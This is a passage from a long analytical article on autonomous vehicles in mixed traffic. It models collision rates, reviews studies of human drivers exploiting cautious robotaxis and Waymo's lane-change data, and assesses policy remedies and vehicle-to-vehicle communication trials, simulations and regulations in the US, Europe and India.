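| 0% | 100% | 1.50 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 1% | 72% | 1.17 | 0.023 | 1.003 |
| 2% | 53% | 0.93 | 0.036 | 0.997 |
| 5% | 20% | 0.54 | 0.051 | 0.955 |
| 10% | 4% | 0.35 | 0.063 | 0.876 |
| 25% | Almost none | 0.30 | 0.113 | 0.694 |
| 50% | Almost none | 0.30 | 0.150 | 0.475 |

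Furth loses his bet here, even though people learn as quickly as he expects. Once nearly everyone has learned, m stops falling, and mixed collisions grow with the number of mixed encounters until self-driving cars reach a 50% share. An early peak would be higher than the one at 50% only if drivers new to self-driving cars were about 21 times as likely to hit one as experienced drivers, instead of five times. For Furth to win, people would have to keep learning past a 25% share, or the cars would have to keep getting better at dealing with people.

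The bet is a poor measure of safety, though, because total collisions rise by less than half a percent and return to the all-human level before the share of self-driving cars reaches 2%. Without learning, m would stay at 1.5 and the break-even share would be 59%. Perfect coordination between self-driving cars would only reduce that to 50%. If mixed traffic does start out more dangerous, how quickly people get used to it matters far more than how well self-driving cars communicate with each other.

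The starting value of 1.5 is made up. The IIHS data pointed to about 0.36 when self-driving cars were still rare. If people's unfamiliarity with them were the main danger, the risk should have been highest then. For roads to be more dangerous at a 50% share than with no self-driving cars, m would have to rise above 1.32, more than three and a half times the IIHS figure, even if a were no lower than 0.36. So for fleets like Waymo's, the pessimistic case holds only if people learn something that makes them more dangerous.

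### Taking advantage of cautious cars

Mixed traffic may get worse at first because people learn to push in front of cars that always give way. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, using an online game in which a person drove a car towards a one-lane bridge as a self-driving car approached from the other side. The car nearer the bridge had the right of way, but the cautious self-driving car would back off the bridge if the person drove onto it. Each of the 55 participants played 20 rounds and earned up to 13 cents a round, less a cent for every two seconds taken.

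About 85% of them forced the car back at least once. They usually took a few rounds to discover that they could, and then tended to do so at every opportunity. Only 32% of the people who always faced the cautious car later described their own driving as fair.

For 37 of the participants, the car retaliated in the round after being bullied by honking and crossing the bridge slowly, so that the person had to wait. Most of these players stopped bullying it after a few rounds. Retaliation would be harder on a real road, where a driver might never meet the same car again and a blocked lane would delay everyone behind. A fleet could in principle share a record of number plates, but that would raise privacy objections. The game also rewarded people for hurrying and carried no risk of injury, so the 85% figure shows how readily people notice that they can exploit the car, but is a poor guide to how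 many would do so in traffic.

Pushier cars don't solve the problem for long either. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025), Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues had people share simulated motorways, junctions and roundabouts with a self-driving car that tried to slow them down, for instance by pulling in front. Forty-five people chose online whether to yield or pass, and ten drove with a steering wheel and pedals. Over 36 encounters, both groups learned to ignore or avoid the car. The drivers had first practised alone until they reached expert scores, so they were probably adapting to the car rather than just improving at the game. In a later test with 20 drivers, software that accounted for people's adaptation influenced them for longer.

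People also respond to how a car drives. Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) found that people in a driving simulator accelerated differently around cars that yielded, cars that didn't, and cars that reacted to what the person was doing (*Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*).

### What drivers do on real roads

Recordings from real traffic show less exploitation than laboratory experiments suggest. Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, examined 7,636 lane changes recorded by Waymo's cars. They used a clustering program to sort the behaviour of both the car changing lanes and the car it moved in front of into two groups, which they called cooperative and defective. A cooperative lane change was slower and shallower, and a cooperative car behind slowed to make room.

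Waymos cooperated more often than people did, in 69% of their own lane changes compared with 58%, and in 33% of cases compared with 26% when another car moved in front of them. How people treated Waymos in the study matters more here. Human drivers changed lanes cooperatively 61% of the time in front of a Waymo and 57% of the time in front of another person. They made room for 32% of Waymos and 25% of other people when they changed lanes. So on average, people were slightly more considerate towards Waymos than towards each other. But a Waymo's unhurried lane change may instead force the car behind to slow down, which the program would also count as cooperation.

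Chung and colleagues then simulated how behaviour might spread if drivers copied successful drivers of their own kind. Cooperation grew when self-driving cars were 20%, 50% and 80% of traffic, and it ended highest at 50%, where Miller expects the most chaos. This is weak evidence against him. The data included no lane changes between two Waymos, so the researchers had to assume that a Waymo would treat another Waymo as it treats a human driver. The data also covered only completed lane changes, which leaves out attempts that failed because nobody gave way. The researchers presented the study mainly as a method because the recordings contained inaccuracies.

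Junctions without traffic lights are a harder test, because drivers there have to negotiate. Rahmani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, found 2,609 conflicts at such junctions in recordings by Waymo and Lyft, which was then developing its own self-driving cars. Their definition of a conflict was much broader than a near miss and included cases where the second car reached the crossing point up to 10 seconds after the first had left.

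When a self-driving car went second, it left a longer gap than a person would. When a person went second behind a self-driving car, the person had to brake harder than behind another human driver:

| Crossing paths | Waymo recordings | Lyft recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap, person behind person | 4.1 s | 4.7 s |
| Average gap, self-driving car behind person | 5.3 s | 7.4 s |
| Braking needed, person behind person | 0.53 m/s² | 0.61 m/s² |
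| Braking needed, person behind self-driving car | 0.69 m/s² | 0.88 m/s² |

Rahmani and colleagues suggest that people slowed down late because they couldn't tell whether the self-driving car would yield. Sivak and Schoettle worried about this kind of misunderstanding, which could raise m. But braking at 0.9 m/s² is gentle. A hard stop on a dry road is about nine times as strong, so few of these drivers can have been close to a collision. The recordings contain no crashes that would show whether the difference makes driving more dangerous.

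The study also found that people took advantage of Lyft's cars more than of Waymo's, going first more often when they had been on course to arrive second. Lyft's cars moved off more slowly and left longer gaps, while Waymo's drove more like people. Lyft recorded its data in Palo Alto and Waymo in six cities, so local habits may explain some of the difference. Still, the finding suggests that extra caution can encourage the behaviour it is meant to guard against, and that m depends partly on a company's driving style.

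Alhuraish and colleagues found that cut-ins left shorter gaps ahead of Waymos, but this finding is open to a similar dispute. Drivers cut in front of Waymos at a median of 52 km/h, compared with 38 km/h in front of other cars. The Waymos then slowed by 2.4 km/h, compared with 1.4 km/h for human drivers, and so restored some of the lost distance. Waymos also keep longer gaps to begin with, which may make room for cut-ins that drivers would otherwise not attempt.

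Some people do exploit the cars. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* describes a driver who goes first at stop signs even when it isn't her turn, because she knows the Waymo will stop. As long as she is right, she only delays the Waymo by a few seconds, but the habit becomes dangerous if the car's behavior changes and she keeps driving the same way.

Waymo has been making its cars "confidently assertive" because cars that are too passive become disruptive, a product director told Bindley (2025) in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*. Some now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery van. A reader commented below Furth's article that drivers in San Francisco had started to ignore deferential Waymos at four-way stops until the cars began to creep forward.

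This makes learning less one-way than in the curve above. Cars that are harder to bully should be exploited less, but each change in driving style makes some of what people have learned out of date. If companies' cars behave differently, drivers have more to learn and may apply what they learned from one company's cars to another's. Rahmani and colleagues suggest some standardisation for this reason, though nobody has yet worked out what the standard should be.

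### Capping, hurrying and separating

Miller proposes three remedies, which cities could combine. They could use permits or fees to keep automation below 50%. They could move selected areas from 30% to 70% automation within a few years. Or they could separate self-driving and human-driven cars by lane, time of day or zone. When Miller reposted the essay in August 2026, Changing Lanes added that Congress was debating a cap on robotaxi numbers and a fee per mile, even though Waymo's 500,000 paid trips a week were only about 0.01% of American car trips.

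A cap just below 50% would do little for safety. In the case most favourable to Miller, where a = h and m = 1.2, extra collisions peak at a 50% share, but a cap at 30% would still allow 84% of that peak number. With better coordination (a = 0.1), total collisions peak at a 15% share, so a cap there would keep traffic at its most dangerous level. If m is below h, any cap would leave roads less safe than letting the share grow. A cap may still make sense for limiting congestion or empty trips.

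Speeding up adoption is more promising if mixed traffic is dangerous, because halving the time spent below the break-even share roughly halves the extra collisions. But Miller's range for doing so, 30% to 70%, is right only if the extra collisions peak in the middle. With m = 1.2 and a = 0.1, the break-even share is 31%, so adoption would speed up only when the extra collisions were almost over. Faster adoption could also backfire if drivers need years to get used to self-driving cars, because many more of those cars would be on the road before they had.

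Separation has the least obvious effect. Each pair of mixed encounters that it prevents becomes one encounter between two human drivers and one between two self-driving cars. It therefore reduces collisions only when m is higher than the midpoint between h and a. The table compares total collisions at a 50% share, assuming the same number of encounters in each case:

| Collision rates (h = 1) | Evenly mixed | Fully separated |
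|---|---|---|
| m = 1.2, a = 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| m = 0.36, a = 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| m = 0.36, a = 0 | 0.43 | 0.50 |

Separating self-driving cars from human drivers would greatly reduce collisions if mixed encounters are dangerous. But if those encounters are as safe as Waymo's record suggests, separation increases collisions, even when self-driving cars never hit each other, because human drivers encounter each other more often. The present evidence is therefore against separate zones as a safety measure on city streets. Motorways could be different, because the IIHS estimate doesn't cover them and a reserved lane would suit the close following that V2V allows.

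## The case for connecting human-driven cars as well

If mixed encounters make roads more dangerous at first, messages between self-driving cars won't solve the problem, because every mixed encounter involves a human driver. Some engineers and governments therefore want radios in human-driven cars too. A driver could then get a warning that the self-driving car ahead is about to stop, and the self-driving car could receive a message that the driver behind has not yet braked. V2V would then lower the mixed rate, m, and the rate between human drivers, h, as well as a, so its benefits would not depend on self-driving cars meeting each other.

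### The effect on the threshold

In the earlier example with h = 1, m = 1.2 and a = 0.1, self-driving cars had to reach 31% of traffic before roads became safer. Suppose that radios in human-driven cars reduce m to 0.95. The starting slope, 2(m−h), changes from +0.4 to −0.1, so collisions fall as soon as self-driving cars join traffic, and there is no longer a threshold to reach. When self-driving cars make up 10% of traffic, total collisions are 1.8% below the all-human level instead of 2.7% above it.

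If messages between human drivers also lower h, say to 0.9, while m falls to 0.95, then m is above h again. The first self-driving cars again add collisions, but to a road that is already safer. Whether a threshold exists then depends on whether the baseline is roads before anyone had a radio or roads where human drivers already have one.

Radios would also spread gradually. Let q be the share of human-driven cars that carry one, and assume that every self-driving car does. A mixed encounter then needs one radio in a human-driven car, while an encounter between two human drivers needs two, so

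m = 1.2 − 0.25q and h = 1 − 0.1q²

| Human-driven cars with radios (q) | h | m | Highest total as self-driving cars spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 1.200 | 1.031 |
| 25% | 0.994 | 1.138 | 1.011 |
| 50% | 0.975 | 1.075 | 0.984 |
| 100% | 0.900 | 0.950 | 0.903 |

Once a little over a third of human-driven cars have radios, total collisions never exceed those on a road with no radios and no self-driving cars. The sizes of the reductions are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them much, because m falls in proportion to the number of radios from the start, while h hardly falls until radios are common.

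For a fleet like Waymo's, m is already far below h, so there is no adoption threshold to remove, and the case for connecting human-driven cars depends on how much it lowers h. While self-driving cars are rare, nearly all encounters are between human drivers, so a 10% cut in h prevents nearly 10% of collisions between vehicles. Cars with Waymo's estimated record (m = a = 0.36) would have to make up about 8% of traffic to achieve the same reduction.

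### Road users hidden from view

In *An Empirical Analysis of Cooperative Perception for Occlusion Risk Mitigation* (2026), Wang, Xie and colleagues at Tsinghua University estimated how many connected vehicles it would take to deal with one kind of danger, a road user whom a driver or sensor can't see. They invented a score for this danger called the Risk of Tracking Loss.

The score starts with two road users, say a cyclist and a car whose view of the cyclist is blocked. While the car can see the cyclist, the risk is zero. While it can't, the risk at each moment is

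k × (relative speed) ÷ (distance)²

capped at 1. The factor k is largest when the two are moving and their predicted positions over the next 0.6 seconds overlap, and it is higher for side-on approaches. With k = 3, a hidden cyclist 10 metres away at a relative speed of 10 m/s scores 0.3, and one 20 metres away scores 0.075. The program adds up these values for as long as the cyclist stays hidden. A full half-second at 0.3 gives 150 milliseconds, meaning the same exposure as 0.15 seconds at maximum risk. Each road user's final score is the worst single episode with any other road user. The researchers call anything above 200 milliseconds high.

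They applied the score to recorded traffic from two datasets. SIND was recorded by drones above junctions in Tianjin, Changchun, Chongqing and Xi'an. They also used a T-junction, a merging lane, a road with several forks and an ordinary road from Waymo's public dataset. They gave every vehicle a 75-metre view in all directions, then randomly chose some to be connected and share what they detected. The table shows how much of the original risk remained for the most exposed tenth of road users. The averages across the 12 cases are calculated here from the published results. The last column shows how much risk would remain if sharing removed it only when both parties to an encounter were connected.

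| Connected share of vehicles (p) | Lowest and highest risk remaining | Average | 1 − p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 85–93% | 89% | 94% |
| 50% | 65–82% | 75% | 75% |
| 75% | 35–64% | 51% | 44% |
| 90% | 16–42% | 31% | 19% |
| 100% | 0–25% | 3% | 0% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that a large gain needs 75% to 90% of vehicles to be connected. The pair arithmetic predicts most of this. It would underestimate the benefit if reports from third vehicles helped a lot, and at a 25% share they do seem to help slightly. At high shares the risk falls more slowly than the arithmetic suggests, probably because the score counts only the worst episode, which one unconnected car can cause. Busy junctions also needed more connected cars. In Changchun, the busiest setting, 42% of the risk between vehicles remained at a 90% share. In the merging lane, a quarter remained even at 100%, because some vehicles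 were out of everyone's sight and no one could report them.

### Warnings for cars that send nothing

The same researchers then let the other cars listen. A robotaxi that sees a pedestrian behind a bus broadcasts the fact, and a human driver nearby gets a warning, although that driver's car broadcasts nothing itself. In this test the connected cars kept their all-round view, while the others had a forward view of 120 degrees. These are the scores for the most exposed tenth in encounters between vehicles in Tianjin:

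| Share of cars that broadcast | Only connected cars share | Other cars receive warnings too |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 124 ms | 124 ms |
| 25% | 104 ms | 18 ms |
| 50% | 59 ms | 4 ms |
| 75% | 43 ms | 0.3 ms |
| 90% | 16 ms | 0.02 ms |

With one-way warnings, 25% of cars achieved more than 75% did under the conventional scheme. This result held in the three scenarios the researchers looked at most closely, two with pedestrians and cyclists and one with merging cars, and it also held under nine changes to the score's settings. Much of the difference again comes from how often a message can pass between two cars. If 25% of cars broadcast and only those cars listen, a message can pass in 6% of encounters. If every car listens, it can pass in 44%.

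The result assumes that any road user who is seen will be avoided. But people often hit things in plain view, and a warning on a screen is weaker than a clear view. At a 25% share, the entire 86-millisecond difference between the two columns comes from warnings to cars that don't broadcast. If the benefit shrinks in proportion to the warnings that fail, one-way warnings at a 25% share would need about 52% of them to work to match conventional sharing at 50%, and about 71% to match it at 75%.

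The 71% figure would be hard to achieve because drivers need time to react. The score gives the most weight to paths that would cross within 0.6 seconds, but Lucas-Estañ and colleagues assume in their emergency-braking study that a driver needs about 0.75 seconds to start braking after an alert. At 50 km/h on a dry road, that driver needs 23 metres to stop, and one who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs 33. A warning would therefore have to arrive well before the moments that the score weights most heavily. The researchers replayed fixed recordings in which no driver responds to a warning, so the study measures exposure to danger rather than collisions.

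The 120-degree view also overstates the benefit of the warnings. Drivers have mirrors and can turn their heads, so they already know about some of the road users that the simulation counts as hidden. When every car was given an all-round view, most scores were below 50 milliseconds, compared with values up to 700 under the narrower view. A car with good sensors on all sides thus avoids much of this risk before it receives any message. The Waymo data are also limited. Each of the four roads contributed 20 seconds of traffic (200 frames at ten a second), compared with 20 minutes for each Chinese junction. Finally, messages in the study arrive instantly and cars relay them to one another, although the European standard for status messages forbids relaying.

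There is also a question about the word "unconnected". A car that receives warnings has a compatible radio, a way of working out its own position, software to judge which reports matter, and a display or loudspeaker. Most engineers would call that car connected. What it lacks is a transmitter and the expensive sensors, and the sensors account for most of the saving. The headline figure of 25% therefore describes a road on which a quarter of cars broadcast and all the rest have receivers. If only some of them do, the requirement becomes

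(share of other cars with receivers) × (share of warnings that work) > 71%

so even if 85% had receivers, about 84% of warnings would have to work.

One-way warnings do have an advantage that the study doesn't measure. The first person to buy a receiver in a city full of broadcasting robotaxis could benefit at once, whereas the first buyer of a two-way radio gets little from it because hardly anyone else has one. The robotaxi company might benefit too. About half of Waymo's injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, and the other driver is probably behind in most of them. Warnings that prevented half of these collisions would remove about a quarter of Waymo's injury crashes, and therefore part of m.

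### Trials with human drivers

The United States has tested V2V on public roads in three large trials. The University of Michigan ran one in Ann Arbor, starting in 2012, with nearly 3,000 cars, trucks and buses. Most carried devices that could only broadcast, and a few hundred could also warn their drivers, the reverse of the Tsinghua arrangement. New York later equipped about 3,000 vehicles, mostly from city fleets, and Tampa equipped about 1,000 private cars and some buses and streetcars.

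The Ann Arbor trial mainly tested whether the radios worked together outside a laboratory, when warnings appeared and what drivers thought of them. In New York and Tampa, researchers could also compare drivers who received warnings with drivers whose equipment recorded the same situations but gave no warnings. This design works well for measuring braking and speed because both groups meet the same kinds of danger.

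None of these trials was large enough to measure crashes between equipped cars. Suppose that 3,000 cars with radios share an area with a million others and each covers 10,000 miles a year. At the human rate in the IIHS data, the 3,000 cars would together have about 85 two-vehicle crashes a year. Only 0.3% of the vehicles they meet have a radio, so about one crash every eight years would involve two equipped cars, and that is the most even a perfect system could prevent. Concentrating the cars in a small city like Ann Arbor makes encounters between them more frequent, but a trial would still need far more cars, or many more years, to show a fall in crashes.

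### Requirements and radio bands

The United States came close to requiring V2V. In January 2017, NHTSA proposed requiring it in all new light vehicles, using the Wi-Fi type of radio or a compatible type. The agency estimated that V2V would avoid $53 billion to $71 billion in crash costs a year once it had spread through the light-vehicle fleet, according to FreightWaves' *NHTSA proposed rule aims to accelerate connected vehicle tech*. The agency based this forecast on estimates of how well warnings would work, since no trial had measured a fall in crashes on that scale.

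NHTSA's notice of withdrawal, in the Federal Register (2023), records 492 comments on the proposal. Most organisations that replied broadly supported a requirement, while most private citizens worried about hacking, privacy or the effect of radio waves on their health.

Changes to the radio rules undermined the plan. In November 2020, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American airwaves, gave the lower 45 MHz of the band to unlicensed uses and left 30 MHz for transport. It also required a move from the Wi-Fi type of radio to cellular V2X, and in April 2023 it granted a waiver that let companies start deploying cellular radios. NHTSA had based its technical requirements and estimates on the older type, and it withdrew the proposal in November 2023 after concluding that it could not reasonably revise it. The withdrawal is evidence that a requirement tied to one type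 of radio can become obsolete before it takes effect. It is not evidence that V2V doesn't work, since NHTSA still said in the notice that V2V and related technologies "hold tremendous promise" for safety.

The FCC made its cellular rules permanent in 2024, but American carmakers can still leave the radios out. The European Union doesn't require them either, and the 2 million cars there with radios have them because manufacturers chose to install them. Jervis (2026), in *New Volvo connected car tech can warn other cars of pedestrians*, reports that electric Volvos can use V2V to warn other drivers of pedestrians, roadworks and other hazards. The value of these warnings depends on which cars can receive them. If only cars of the same make could receive them, and that make had 2% of traffic, a warning could pass in 0.04% of encounters. China is combining its cellular radios with roadside equipment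 in 20 pilot areas that the government selected in 2024.

India has gone furthest towards requiring V2V systems, though its rule was still a draft in August 2026. From October 2027, any V2V system that a manufacturer chose to fit would have to meet an Indian standard called AIS-230, and from October 2028, manufacturers would have to fit one, according to IANS's *Centre proposes smart safety system for vehicles to prevent collisions* (2026). The road ministry allowed 30 days for comments, according to Business Today's *India's next road safety upgrade?* (2026).

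5GAA (2026), an association of car and telecoms companies that promotes cellular V2X, confirms both dates in its reply to the draft, G.S.R. 665(E). The association supports the plan but points out that AIS-230 isn't finished and that makers will need time after it is. It suggests keeping October 2028 as the first date for a requirement and setting later dates for some types of vehicle. The draft covers categories L, M and N, which means motorcycles and three-wheelers as well as cars, buses and lorries. This scope is ambitious, and it matters for safety because a motorcycle with its own radio doesn't depend on another vehicle's sensors to report it.

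India's telecoms regulator, TRAI (2026), also opened a consultation on V2X rules in April. In June, the carmakers' association, SIAM (2026), welcomed the government's decision in principle to use cellular V2X and the band from 5875 to 5925 MHz. That month the government also exempted vehicle units operating between 5875 and 5905 MHz from radio licences, according to World Trade Scanner's *OBU for Communication Exempted from Radio Licence but Type Approval Remains*. The United States has chosen the same family of radio, but its transport band now runs from 5895 to 5925 MHz and overlaps India's licence-free range by only 10 MHz. A car built for one market may therefore need different settings in the other.

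### Cost, waiting and ignored warnings

Putting a radio in every car is expensive even if each radio is cheap. Autocar India puts the cost at 5,000 to 7,000 rupees per unit, less than $100, and cites reports suggesting about 50 billion rupees for the whole programme, which would pay for 7 to 10 million units. The charge is small on a new car, but it would add 5% to 7% to the price of a 100,000-rupee motorcycle. Supporters can reply that each radio also benefits every other road user who can receive its signal. This is also the usual argument for requiring the radios, since buyers who weigh only their own benefit will buy too few.

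The longer objection concerns fleet turnover. A rule for new vehicles leaves older ones on the road for many years. If new vehicles replace 6% of the fleet each year and all of them carry two-way radios, progress looks like this:

| Years after the rule starts | Vehicles with radios | Encounters in which both have one | Encounters a message can reach if all older vehicles get receivers |
|---|---|---|---|
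| 5 | 30% | 9% | 51% |
| 10 | 60% | 36% | 84% |
| 15 | 90% | 81% | 99% |

Receivers for older vehicles would make the largest difference in the early years. For this reason, 5GAA asks India to clarify the rules for such add-on devices. The licence exemption that World Trade Scanner describes also covers units that a person carries. Owners may not buy these receivers, so the last column is a best case.

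This is slow, but waiting for self-driving cars to meet each other could take longer. In RAND's early-introduction scenario, self-driving cars take 40 years to reach 80% of miles driven. If their share grew steadily, they would account for 20% of miles after ten years, and only 4% of encounters would be between two of them. With a rule requiring radios in new vehicles, both vehicles would have radios in 36% of encounters by then.

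Drivers might also ignore the warnings. At the human crash rate in the IIHS data, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year has a police-reported crash with one other vehicle about once in 30 years. A system that warned this driver once a week would give about 1,500 warnings for each such crash. Some would concern real near misses, but a driver who repeatedly brakes for no reason may well stop braking. Designers can make warnings rarer by waiting until a collision is more likely, but this leaves drivers less time to respond.

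Another remedy is to send the message to the car's automatic emergency braking instead of relying on the driver. This removes the human reaction time, and the assumption that cars avoid every road user they detect would then be closer to the truth. But a car with automatic braking already has a camera or radar facing the road ahead, so the message can help only when those sensors would have missed the danger or detected it too late.

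## How much communication adds to a car that already sees well

Supporters and sceptics of V2V disagree first about how far messages would lower a, the collision rate between two self-driving cars. A fair test compares the same cars in the same situations with and without messages. Comparing connected self-driving cars with ordinary human drivers doesn't isolate the effect of messages, because most of the difference in collisions may come from the automated driving.

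No public road has enough connected self-driving cars for such a test, so almost all the evidence comes from simulations.

### Sudden braking on a motorway

Lucas-Estañ and colleagues simulated 5 kilometres of motorway with two lanes in each direction, an average speed of 130 km/h and 60 vehicles per kilometre. One car braked suddenly at 9 m/s², and the researchers counted collisions among the cars behind it, including chain collisions. They varied the share of vehicles that had driver assistance, V2X radios or both, and compared each result with the result when no vehicle had either.

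| Equipment | Share of vehicles needed to halve collisions |
|---|---|
| Driver assistance | 66% |
| V2X | 55% |
| Both | 45% |

Driver assistance did better than V2X until about 20% of vehicles had the equipment. A car with radar can detect that the car ahead is braking whatever equipment that car has, so the chance of detection grows in proportion to the share of cars with radar. A V2X warning requires both cars to have a radio, so the chance of detection grows roughly with the square of the share of cars with V2X. At a 55% share, 30% of pairs of cars can exchange a warning.

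Radios could halve collisions even when only 30% of pairs have them, probably because a driver in a line of traffic can receive a warning from more than one car. If 55% of cars have radios, there is an 80% chance that at least one of the two cars ahead has one. A driver who brakes early also gives everyone behind more time to react.

The equipment also made the remaining collisions less severe. Driver assistance reduced the proportion of these collisions in which the cars' speeds differed by more than 30 m/s (108 km/h), and adding V2X either left that proportion unchanged or reduced it further.

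However, every car in this simulation has a human driver, who takes 2.5 seconds to react unaided and 0.75 seconds after an alert. If a car and the one ahead of it brake equally hard from 130 km/h, the driver behind needs a gap of 90 metres unaided and about 30 metres with an alert. The simulated cars averaged 33 or 67 metres apart in each lane, depending on whether the density of 60 vehicles per kilometre covers one direction or both. The alerts prevented so many collisions because a typical gap was too short for an unaided driver but about long enough for a warned one.

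A self-driving car that reacts in 0.3 seconds needs a gap of only 11 metres without a radio. Almost every gap on this motorway would be long enough, so V2V would have few collisions left to prevent unless the cars followed each other much more closely. The crash record supports this, at least on city streets, where Waymos rarely run into the vehicle ahead. The simulation's halving of collisions is therefore good evidence for putting radios in human-driven cars, but it can't be used to estimate how much V2V would reduce a self-driving car's collisions.

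### Crossings with a blocked view

V2V should help a self-driving car most when something hides the other vehicle. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (Zimmermann, Llatser and colleagues, 2025) simulated 4,175 crossings in which a building or a row of parked cars hid a car or bicycle coming from the side. Without braking, every crossing ended in a collision.

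The researchers, who work for the car-parts maker Bosch, compared two systems. One was ordinary automatic emergency braking, which uses only on-board sensors and brakes at up to 9 m/s². The other added gentler braking of 4 m/s² that a V2X message could trigger. They kept this braking gentle because current V2X messages don't meet the safety standard carmakers require for full emergency braking.

| On-board sensors | Collisions avoided by sensors alone | Collisions avoided with V2X added |
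|---|---|---|
| One camera | 39% | 87–100% |
| One camera and one radar | 62% | 92–100% |
| One camera and five radars | 64% | 92–100% |

The ranges in the last column depend on how early the gentle brake can act. The lower figure is for 1.25 seconds before the predicted collision, and the higher figure is for 2 seconds.

Adding one radar to the camera avoided another 23% of collisions. The radar had a wider view and sat 25 centimetres from the front of the car, while the camera sat 1.4 metres back. Sensors that are further forward can see around a corner sooner, so better-placed sensors can provide some of what V2X does. Even the best sensor set in the table is much simpler than Waymo's.

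These vehicles all drove straight ahead at constant speed. *Analyzing the performance of a V2X-enhanced braking system in real-world crash situations* (Zimmermann, Mönnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a more realistic test, based on reconstructions of 925 real crashes around Hanover and Dresden. In each, the front of a car had hit the side of another car or a bicycle, and someone was injured. The test replayed the recorded paths, speeds, obstructions and road grip with automatic braking added. Sensors alone avoided 34% to 39% of the crashes, and sensors with V2X avoided 75% to 88%. The best result fell from 100% to 88% because real drivers do things like steer and accelerate just before a crash.

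The gain from V2X still looks very large, but late detection was not the main reason the sensor system failed. With one camera and one radar, the system avoided 36% of the crashes, and the main problems in the rest were:

| Why automatic braking failed | Share of the 925 crashes |
|---|---|
| The road was more slippery than the software assumed | 28% |
| The software waited because the driver could still have swerved | 15% |
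| The sensors detected the other vehicle too late | 13% |

When the researchers gave the software the true road grip and dropped the rule about swerving, it avoided 62% of the crashes without radio. This is a fairer baseline for a self-driving car, which has no driver to wait for and can estimate grip, though not perfectly. Late detection then accounts for about 14% of all the crashes. If V2V prevented all of these crashes and no others, it would reduce the remaining crashes by a little over a third.

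Going from the 62% to the 88% for the full V2X system would be a reduction of about 70%, but this comparison includes the effect of braking earlier as well as that of having more information. The sensor brake could start no earlier than 1.25 seconds before the predicted collision, while the V2X brake could start at 2 seconds. When the V2X brake was also limited to 1.25 seconds, it avoided 41% by itself, not much more than the 36% for the sensor brake. The two brakes together still avoided about 75%, probably because the gentle one had slowed the car before the other took over. A self-driving car could also brake gently and early using only its own sensors, but neither study tested this.

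The replays also kept the human driver's approach speed at the junction. A self-driving car can slow down before a blind corner, which would leave fewer collisions for V2V to prevent. Waymo's low rate of injury crashes at intersections suggests that its cars do something like this.

Both studies also assume that every vehicle has a radio and that every message within a range of 56 metres arrives, which favours V2X. But they leave out a possible benefit, because only one of the two vehicles brakes, while two connected self-driving cars approaching the same corner could both slow down.

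### Lane changes

A car without V2V can often avoid a collision by waiting, so part of the benefit of communication may be shorter delays. *Highway Safety and Traffic Flow Analysis of Mixed traffic* (Ioannou and Monteiro, 2022) examined this trade-off on a simulated motorway. The unconnected self-driving cars looked for a gap in the next lane that would be safe even if a nearby vehicle braked as hard as it could. The connected cars could also signal a car in that lane to open such a gap. Ioannou and Monteiro called a lane change risky if worst-case braking could have led to a collision.

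The table gives the results for fleets of a single type, with 3,000 vehicles an hour entering the motorway:

| Fleet | Risky lane changes | Completed lane changes | Vehicles per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 417 | 569 | 2,880 |
| Unconnected self-driving cars, accepting no risk | 1.6 | 190 | 2,640 |
| Unconnected self-driving cars, accepting small risks | 1.9 | 536 | 2,880 |
| Connected self-driving cars, accepting no risk | 0 | 539 | 3,000 |

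Unconnected cars that accepted no risk sometimes got stuck in a lane and held up the traffic behind them. Unconnected cars matched the flow of human traffic only when they accepted small risks, while connected cars exceeded it without accepting any. Even then, only about one in 280 of the unconnected cars' lane changes was risky, compared with none for connected cars, so the difference in safety was tiny. Most of the improvement over human drivers came from automation, and V2V mainly made traffic smoother.

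The few risky lane changes by the most cautious unconnected cars happened when two cars moved into the same lane from opposite sides at the same moment. Messages between the cars could prevent this, but so could letting a car turn back when it detected the other, which the simulation didn't allow.

The need to accept risk also depended on traffic. When 6,000 vehicles an hour entered, the road was congested, and the cautious unconnected cars already had a higher flow than human drivers, at 4,440 vehicles an hour compared with 4,080. Connected cars reached 4,680.

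V2V might still improve safety indirectly. A company whose cars hold up traffic has a reason to make them drive more assertively, as Waymo has done. In the simulation, unconnected cars set to accept medium risks made 293 risky lane changes, and traffic flowed no better than with cars set to accept small risks. If connected cars can coordinate a gap, their makers have less reason to choose the riskier setting. This would help only where the car in the next lane also has a V2V radio. The study also counted risky situations rather than collisions.

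### Tests in which the car drives

Most research on cooperative perception tests how well cars detect objects in recorded data. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) attempts the difficult step of converting detection scores into a number of collisions, for a junction that has about 11 collisions a year with human drivers. It assumes that self-driving cars without V2X would prevent 30% to 70% of these, and estimates that cooperative perception would prevent 57% to 66% of the rest. The estimate relies on a statistical link between detection scores and collisions. No car had to use the extra information to avoid a collision, so the result isn't evidence about a.

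Better cooperative perception does not necessarily lead to better planning, according to MDrive, a closed-loop benchmark cited in *CoVLM-Bench* (2026). A car can detect a hazard and still respond badly. Closed-loop tests can show this because software drives a simulated car, and each action changes what happens next. Most V2X datasets don't allow such tests, according to *Roadside-Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2026).

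One reason may be that driving software gets little practice in using messages. *CoSel* (Li, Que and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,158 occasions on which an expert driving program braked in simulated traffic. In 97.7% of them, the car could already see the cause when it started to brake, and none was a genuine case of braking for something ahead that only a roadside sensor could see. Software that learns by imitating such a driver has almost no examples of a message that should change its decision.

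Their system, CoSel, therefore keeps messages out of the planner, the main driving software, which uses the car's own cameras to propose several paths and speeds. A separate program predicts where other road users will go, using both shared information and the car's own detections. If the planner's first choice looks too dangerous, CoSel picks the closest safe alternative. Connected cars also share their plans and follow a common rule about who goes first.

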